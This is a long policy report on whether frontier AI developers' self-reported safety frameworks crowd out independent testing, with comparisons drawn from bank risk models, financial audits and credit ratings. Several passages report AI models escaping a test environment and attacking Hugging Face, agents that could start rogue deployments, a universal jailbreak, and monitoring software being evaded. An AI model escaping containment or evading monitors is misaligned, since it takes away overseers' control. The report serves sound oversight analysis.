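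The September allegation was simpler. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although its new legal framework provided for them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to the tests it had published under the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders can see that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but not whether OpenAI's staff assigned them privately or never did the work. Neither allegation appears to have led to a penalty so far.

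Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that it had run further evaluations.

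In August 2025, xAI set a limit on dishonesty: it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk, and Zhu found no published account of the change.

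California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Although the alleged conduct includes breaking those policies, the complaint's heading cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified.

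The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a state prosecutor has had trouble getting the evidence needed to compare the company's promises with its conduct. The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

Two days after the suit, Governor Newsom recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and that it require independent testing throughout development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had signed SB 53 a year earlier, and relying on companies' self-written frameworks evidently hadn't ended his interest in outside checks. The dozens of incidents in 2026 probably influenced his recommendation more than the frameworks' contents did.

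### In defence of frameworks that companies write and revise

Some revisions correct mistakes. Developers wrote the early frameworks for models that didn't yet exist, and a threshold or test that looked sensible in 2023 can turn out to measure the wrong thing. If the law made promises hard to change, companies would presumably promise less at the start. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 on related grounds, arguing that AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench bad policies. It favors letting companies design their own practices while government gathers evidence and verifies their claims. Verification is the weak point, because California's emergency office has no power to test a model. Singer and colleagues themselves want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models.

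Strict promises can also distort the assessments they depend on. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very expensive pause. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, dropping the promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, may have made Anthropic more honest in its assessments while weakening its framework.

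This defence would be more convincing if Anthropic had kept its earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, pointed out that the company removed that promise well before it gave up the pause. Independent testing would relieve the pressure more directly, because the people with money at stake would no longer be the only ones deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

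Written commitments do give outsiders something to check. The Midas Project could make a specific allegation about risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a document that provided for them, and the studies by Zhu and by Stelling and colleagues could not have been done without published frameworks. Published commitments therefore crowd in a modest amount of outside scrutiny, but it mostly compares documents with other documents, and none of it involved testing a model. Employees can use a written promise too, since it is easier to object that a launch breaks the company's policy than that it seems unwise.

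It is harder to establish whether paperwork changes what AI developers do. Edelman thought that even offices set up for show could end up employing people who pushed for real change. At the plants Toffel and Short studied, toxic releases fell after companies disclosed violations and committed to regular internal audits, at least according to the plants' own figures. OpenAI gave Astra a High rating in biology and released it with the safeguards its framework requires for that rating. That is what should happen if the framework works, but the company might have added the safeguards anyway, and no study seems to have isolated the effect of a framework on a frontier developer's decisions.

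### Telling theater from real compliance

The most informative cases are those in which a commitment is hard to keep. If a test result triggers such a commitment and dated internal records show that the developer then delayed the launch or added safeguards it hadn't planned, the framework changed a decision. If the developer instead reinterprets the commitment or rewrites it just before it would apply, and launches on the original date, the commitment was only for show. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's coding model look more like the second case, but neither company's original plans are public.

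With enough models, an outsider could also compare those that score just below a threshold with those that score just above it. If compliance is real, the models just above should have clearly stronger safeguards. If compliance is theater, safeguards would be much the same on both sides, or implausibly many models would score just below the threshold. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent against a limit of 50, which should prompt a closer look, though one such score proves nothing.

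Loosened promises offer a similar test: if outside testing falls after "will" becomes "may", the old wording probably had some effect. OpenAI weakened its promise of external access in 2025, but SecureBio still got to test Astra in 2026, so some outside testing has continued. To tell whether outsiders would have had more than four business days under the old wording, one would need a record of who asked OpenAI for access before and after the change, and what they got.

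## Money, staff and access for independent AI testers

After the European code arrived in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, several independent testing organisations grew and a few testers got much deeper access to models. If reliance on self-reports made outside testing seem unnecessary, testers should instead have found it harder to raise money, hire people and get access. However, the time that testers get with a model before its release doesn't seem to have improved.

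### Who pays for outside testing

The largest known funding increase is at METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months.

| Date | Organisation | Amount | Main source | Staff |
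|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | METR | $13.6 million in contributions | Donors | |
| October 2024 | RAND and METR together | About $38 million committed | Philanthropy | |
| January 2026 | AVERI | $7.5 million raised, $13 million sought | Donors, including AI companies' employees | 14 planned |
| August 2026 | METR | About $71 million committed in six months | Donors | Fewer than 50 |
| August 2026 | Vals AI | $40 million | Investors | About 30, up from 8 in the same year |

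The jump from $13.6 million in 2024 to $71 million in commitments in 2026 exaggerates METR's growth if donors pay over several years. Over three years, $71 million is about $24 million a year, less than twice the 2024 total. Over five, it is about $14 million a year, hardly more than in 2024. The $38 million is a better baseline because it was also a commitment. RAND (2024), a research organisation, announced that it would share this money with METR to develop tests and run them on each new generation of models. METR's 2026 commitments are nearly twice that whole sum, so some of the growth is probably real.

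Testers could still be falling behind the companies they test. If METR's yearly income rose by a factor of 1.7, it would still shrink relative to developers if their spending grew faster. CNBC notes that the leading labs have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, some OpenAI researchers use more than $7,000 worth of AI a day. That is more than $1.75 million each over 250 working days, so METR's contributions for 2024 would have covered the AI use of about eight such researchers. These figures show the difference in scale, but determining whether it is widening would require developers' yearly spending on new models and the budgets of Apollo Research, Transluce and the British and American government institutes.

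The source of testers' funding matters as much as the amount. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, although the companies let it use their models for free. AVERI, which promotes independent audits, accepts donations from these employees, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, also led *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he has a professional stake in the outside checks that the paper recommends.

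METR gets some of its money from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute donates to it, and the European AI Office pays it for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The European contract is a small part of METR's income. Under that contract and the Commission's contract with SecureBio's consortium, a regulator that receives developers' reports also pays outsiders to work out how to examine the risks.

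Investors mostly fund work other than tests of catastrophic risk. Vals AI, for example, measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, which helps businesses choose between them. Its growth suggests that private demand for outside measurement is strong, but not that anyone will pay for tests of catastrophic risk.

Developers pay some evaluators directly. Anthropic is funding Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test Anthropic's safeguards from inside the company. This is second-party evaluation, and NPR reports that another part of Accenture already helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Before SB 53 became law, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) called the funding of assessors "brittle and unsustainable"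 because small organisations could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

### Too few people

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation is short of talent rather than money. Before the $71 million in new commitments, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. The commitments would pay 50 people that top salary for almost three years, leaving aside computing and other costs.

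When outside testers are short of staff, self-reports could displace testing by taking up staff time, even if donors keep giving. A tester who spends a month reviewing a developer's document can't spend that month testing a model. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. It also summarised two pre-release evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and worked on other projects.

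The reviews are fairly good evidence of crowding in on a small scale, because nobody could have reviewed Anthropic's reports if Anthropic hadn't written them. Reviewers can also see much more than the published text. For its review, METR (2025) saw an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review and the evidence behind one of Anthropic's threshold decisions. But the developer's report still shapes what the reviewers look at, and METR might have chosen other questions. Whether total verification rises depends on what the reviewers would otherwise have done.

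### Days with the model, and access to what lies behind it

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. SecureBio had only four business days with Astra in 2026, although OpenAI had agreed to five and has signed the European code. Dave Kasten of the testing group Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects the time pressure to get worse.

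Testers sometimes run out of time or access when a check matters most. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all of a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word and the results of tests the company had commissioned.

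Depth of access has improved more. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and some information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says the access let it state such a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. One of its researchers also spent three weeks working inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

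These arrangements show how access has developed:

| Date | Outsiders and subject | Time or staff | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | METR, on internal models at four companies | | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose |
| June 2026 | METR, on GPT-5.6 Sol before release | | OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post |
| August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, on the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
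| October 2026 | METR, inside Anthropic | Six people | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| November 2026 | Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | Six people, four months | Redactions; limits on using what employees say |

Developers gave the longest and deepest access arrangements to a few organisations they chose. Anthropic now has three tiers of access, and only the third resembles an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* puts METR in that tier and SecureBio in the first, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

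How much access a tester needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far the auditor could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing it had. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing helped more than seeing inside. In another audit, where the developer could pass off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access to the model's internal workings was decisive. That experiment used small models built for the purpose, but it more closely resembles checking a self-report, since the auditor had to find out whether the developer was telling the truth. A law that gave testers more days but no deeper access might do little for this kind of check.

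Developers have good reason to be careful about access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models' activity had spread beyond the intended limits during security tests by two outside partners. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Why the growth of 2026 doesn't settle the cause

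METR began raising money soon after SB 53 took effect, which fits the idea that reporting laws encourage outside checks. The Hugging Face attack is unlikely to explain all of the donations, because OpenAI revealed the attack in July, when most of the six months of fundraising had passed, and METR published its investigation only after announcing the money. But models were also improving quickly in those months, and METR's report on the four companies came out in May. Donors could have responded to either without thinking about California's law.

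For the embedded assessments, the explanations that compete with the law are much clearer. In September, after the summer's incidents and warnings about the technology from researchers who had left Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators into the company. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. The White House accord followed, and OpenAI cited it when it announced its own assessors in November. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, also points to the approaching elections and to a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter rules. The accord was a change of direction for the administration, whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

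OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, in what was the most important outside investigation of the year. California's reporting duty probably didn't prompt this. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. OpenAI's decision is evidence against the idea that companies do only what the law requires, but it doesn't much support either side of the argument over whether relying on self-reports crowds out independent verification.

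Growth is also compatible with crowding out. Suppose outsiders spend an average of 10 days testing each model from developers covered by a reporting law, and 18 days a year after it takes effect. For developers that the law doesn't cover, the average rises from 6 days to 12. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the law's effect is

(18 − 10) − (12 − 6) = 2 extra days

If testing of the uncovered developers had instead risen from 6 days to 18, the same calculation would give −4. Each covered model would have received four fewer days of testing because of the law, even though testing of the covered developers had almost doubled.

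No real group of companies can serve as a comparison group of developers the law doesn't cover. Those below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million have less dangerous models and attract less attention. The incidents and the promises by chief executives mostly concerned the large companies, so the two groups would have changed by different amounts even without the law. Testers are also scarce, so some who went to work inside OpenAI may have left smaller developers untested, which would make the law look better than it was. Comparing Europe with America is no easier, because developers generally release the same model in both places, and a test done for one benefits the other.

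Better records would help more than better statistical methods. Developers could log each request for access, with its date, the access requested, the answer and the number of days given. Funders could record why they turned down proposals for outside testing, including whether they thought the developers' own reports were enough. Evaluators could publish how they divide their time between reviewing developers' documents and running their own tests. Such records could be put to use in Illinois, where audits don't start until 2028, so there is still time to collect about a year of data beforehand. Researchers will probably learn less from New York's law when it takes effect in January, because the companies it covers already report to California.

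### Who decides what the public learns

Testers who accept no money from AI developers still depend on them for access. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It has also worked from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who understand frontier models have often worked with those who build them.

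AI developers can set strict conditions on what evaluators publish. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. In September, Anthropic's Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. Yet as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

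A developer may be able to influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood Research had to answer seven agreed questions about the Hugging Face attack and couldn't query the main model involved. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that not wanting to deter developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. As long as access is voluntary, a frontier developer can put this pressure on outside investigators without making an explicit threat, which few audited firms can do to their auditors.

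OpenAI's agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire gave outsiders more access than they had a year earlier, but less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

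*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms in more detail. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed, as OpenAI concedes. Transluce gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an outside check. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain how redactions weaken its evidence. Thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although SB 53 makes a developer's compliance with its framework enforceable.

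### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also depend on employees who can explain what the documents leave out. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. Wang feared the firings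 would discourage the remaining staff from working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also described a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, but didn't say what the breach was. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said many of its researchers worked productively with outside organisations.

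Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who shares secrets without permission, and it may have legal reasons not to give details. But if Korbak's description of the meeting is accurate, other employees couldn't tell from his case which conversations with METR were safe. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but that fear would be understandable whichever account is true.

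Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month. The terms for Apollo still closely control conversations with staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee who wanted to tell Apollo that a safety report was misleading would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge, a month after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over talking to outsiders.

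## Banks' own risk models and auditors paid by their clients

Frontier developers have been reporting under SB 53 for less than a year, which is too short to show how regulators' reliance on those reports affects outside checks. Finance has a much longer record. Since Basel II in 2007, bank regulators have let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate their capital requirements, though the regulators found those estimates hard to check. American law has required public companies to file audited accounts since the 1930s, which gives investors an outside check, but the companies pay the auditors.

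### How a lower estimate frees capital

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders. Losses on loans come out of it first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. Capital is also expensive, and banks generally want to use less of it than regulators would like.

A committee of regulators that meets in Basel agrees the international minimum. For a single loan, the basic calculation is

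capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Under the committee's original 1988 rules, a loan to a company normally had a risk weight of 100 percent, however likely the company was to default. A bank could therefore lend to riskier companies at higher interest without needing more capital. Basel II was meant to fix this by letting banks use their own statistical models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A formula then converted the estimate into a risk weight.

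Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, give figures for a typical corporate loan. For a loan of $100 million, they work out like this:

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Risk weight | 90% | 75% |
| Capital the bank needs for the loan | $7.2 million | $6.0 million |
| Lending that $7.2 million of capital supports | $100 million | $120 million |

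The borrower is equally likely to default in both columns. With the lower estimate, the bank needs 17 percent less capital for the same loan, or can lend 20 percent more with the capital it has.

Supervisors did check the models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years, get the supervisor's approval, and validate the model every year afterwards. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisor didn't have the resources to examine all the models at once.

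### What banks reported when the estimate counted

That shortage of resources allowed Behn and colleagues to run an unusually good test. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach, and these banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time as the supervisor approved the models. They also estimated default probabilities for portfolios still waiting for approval, but those estimates didn't affect capital requirements. Some companies borrowed from two of these banks at once, and the estimate affected capital requirements at only one of them. Both banks were estimating the probability that the same company would default within a year.

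Banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower where those estimates were used to set capital requirements. For a typical borrower, that reduces the capital requirement by roughly 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The low estimates were also wrong. They averaged 1.8 percent between 2008 and 2012, while 2.1 to 3.0 percent of these loans defaulted each year. In the portfolios still waiting for approval, the estimates averaged 2.6 percent and actual default rates ranged from 1.9 to 2.6 percent, so the banks were, if anything, slightly too pessimistic. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates to set capital requirements would have raised the capital the banks needed by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

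The banks seem to have known roughly how risky the loans were, because they charged more interest on those with lower risk estimates (8.8 percent on average, against 7.9 percent on the others). They also understated risk most when they had the most to gain, for instance when they were short of capital.

Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud. Banks didn't go back and lower the estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. They underestimated risk more in loans they made after the reform, and under the version of the rules that let them estimate more of the inputs. The approved models were better than the others at telling which borrowers were more likely to default, but they put the overall level of risk too low. A supervisor who examined only how well a model ranked borrowers would have been impressed. Something similar could happen with a frontier AI developer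 whose tests are technically excellent but whose thresholds are lenient.

Plosser and Santos studied large loans made jointly by banks in the United States. Their data covered 15 banks, some of them foreign, and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's risk estimate for a borrower with the median estimate among the banks sharing the loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, and another's were 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A main capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the typical estimate.

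Unlike the German study, this one compares banks' estimates with each other and not with later defaults, so it doesn't show which banks were right. The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos looked at changes within the same bank over time, which wouldn't be explained by low-capital banks being consistently more optimistic. Low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, so the estimates seem to have left out information that the banks used to set those rates.

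Both studies found less bias where outsiders already had a view of the borrower. In the American data, a bank's capital made less difference to its estimates for publicly traded companies, which usually have public credit ratings. Behn and colleagues found weaker results for German companies with outside ratings, though only 0.1 percent of the companies in their sample had such ratings. They suggest that a supervisor could more easily catch a bank whose estimate clashed with a public rating. If that is right, an outside rating can make a bank more careful even before anyone compares the numbers. OpenAI would have had a similar reason to be careful with its virology score for Astra if it knew that SecureBio would produce one too.

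Simple crowding out doesn't explain any of this. Under the old rules, supervisors had little need to verify a bank's default estimates, because the estimates didn't affect its capital. Basel II gave them a reason to examine the models, so outside checking probably increased, but not enough to match regulators' greater reliance on the banks' numbers. Similarly, an AI regulator could employ more testers than before and still be worse informed, if it had also begun to base more important decisions on what developers report.

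### Limits on the models

The Basel committee responded with an agreement, completed in 2017, that restricts how banks use their own models. Banks can't use the most flexible modeling approach for loans to large companies or other banks. A bank's total risk-weighted assets also can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. This floor limits how much a bank can gain from its own estimates, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether they are accurate.

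The floor still leaves a good deal of room. If all of a bank's loans were like the one in the example, the lower estimate would give the bank a risk weight of 75 percent, compared with 100 percent under the standard approach. Because 75 percent is just above the floor, the bank would keep the whole saving.

Behn and colleagues regard limits on banks' discretion as a step in the right direction. In an earlier summary for the Cato Institute, they were more sceptical of the reforms, because these kept the models and made the rules more complex. They don't claim that the old flat weights were better overall. The banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others, and some of that lending may have been useful.

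### Company accounts and the people who check them

A company's accounts are also a self-report, but an outsider has to check them. After the crash of 1929, the Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold securities to the public to file financial statements certified by an independent accountant. A 1934 law created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it demand certified accounts every year. Congress left the audits to private firms hired by the companies being audited. Arthur Carter, who represented New York's accountants at a 1933 hearing, told a senator that "our conscience" audited the auditors.

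The auditing profession largely regulated itself for almost seventy years, until the Enron scandal. Enron, an energy-trading company, had used a web of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and it went bankrupt a few weeks later. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so an auditor who refused to approve the accounts would have risked losing both sets of fees.

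Still, $52 million was less than one percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for one client. The Houston partners who handled the account probably saw more reason to take that risk, because much of their own standing depended on keeping Enron happy. A large testing company could have the same problem with a frontier developer, even if that developer provided only a small part of its income.

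Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that losing clients, as Andersen did, is the kind of penalty that should keep auditors honest. He doubts that it still does, because so few large accounting firms are left that governments have avoided destroying another. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were by contrast fined $745,000.

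The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. The board inspects the largest firms every year.

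The company still pays its auditor, however. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

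Despite Enron, company accounts are probably the best large example of self-reports and outside checks growing together. Listed companies have to buy an audit every year, so audit firms can train staff and develop methods without depending on donors the way METR does. Many large American companies already had auditors before 1933 because investors and lenders wanted them, but Congress made audits compulsory along with the accounts, so disclosure alone didn't produce this growth. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires audits as well as disclosure.

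### The audit regulator in 2026

PCAOB inspectors found that the firm had signed off on the accounts without enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025, and *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results for the six largest.

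A deficiency in these rates means that the auditor did too little work, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong, and inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. But even after two decades of inspections, and in a field with detailed standards, auditors were doing inadequate work in a large share of the audits that inspectors examined. Investors who had only the auditor's signature couldn't have told which audits these were.

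Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34 percent of the files it inspected in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. This decline suggests that the improvement in the United States isn't only due to inspectors going easier on firms.

The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, has meanwhile become weaker. The SEC (2026), which oversees it, cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee that funds the board functions like a tax on public companies and broker-dealers. According to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026), the SEC and PCAOB brought 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before, and penalties fell by 66 percent. The PCAOB brought most of its cases before its chair resigned in July. Mondaq's *PCAOB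 Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, supports reassessing the inspection programme, and that the board has delayed a new standard on how firms control the quality of their audits.

Inspections are losing money and support while the inspectors find fewer problems. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, better inspection results could make an inspection budget hard to defend, although Atkins justified the cut by citing the burden on business, not those results. It is too early to tell whether audits will get worse. Even the reduced budget is about five times the $71 million that donors recently committed to METR, and it pays only for checking the auditors.

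### Credit ratings

Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. They once sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. American bank regulators had relied on ratings since the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying low-rated bonds. In 1975 the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Basel II's standard approach also used ratings.

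Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. According to Scholl, when an analyst thought a security didn't deserve the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link the rating errors to agencies' financial incentives. In one, an agency's team for monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than its team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged issuers had more business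 at stake.

Credit ratings are the part of financial history that looks most like crowding out, although they were outsiders' opinions and not self-reports. If a rule lets an investor hold a bond because of its grade, the investor can comply without examining the mortgages behind it. Congress evidently thought this was a problem, since it used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to make federal agencies remove ratings from their rules. It is hard to say how much more checking investors would have done without the rules, because the securities were complicated and many investors might have trusted a top grade anyway.

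### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Rules on financial auditors usually change for everyone at once, often just after a scandal, so it is hard to tell what effect the changes had. The cleanest test of who should pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors needed certificates, which they could lose for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, a form of the rotation that Congress rejected after Enron. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator believed the reports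 were useless and barely read them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to redesign the system. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each plant under the new rules an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

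The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced re-checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both sets of rules.

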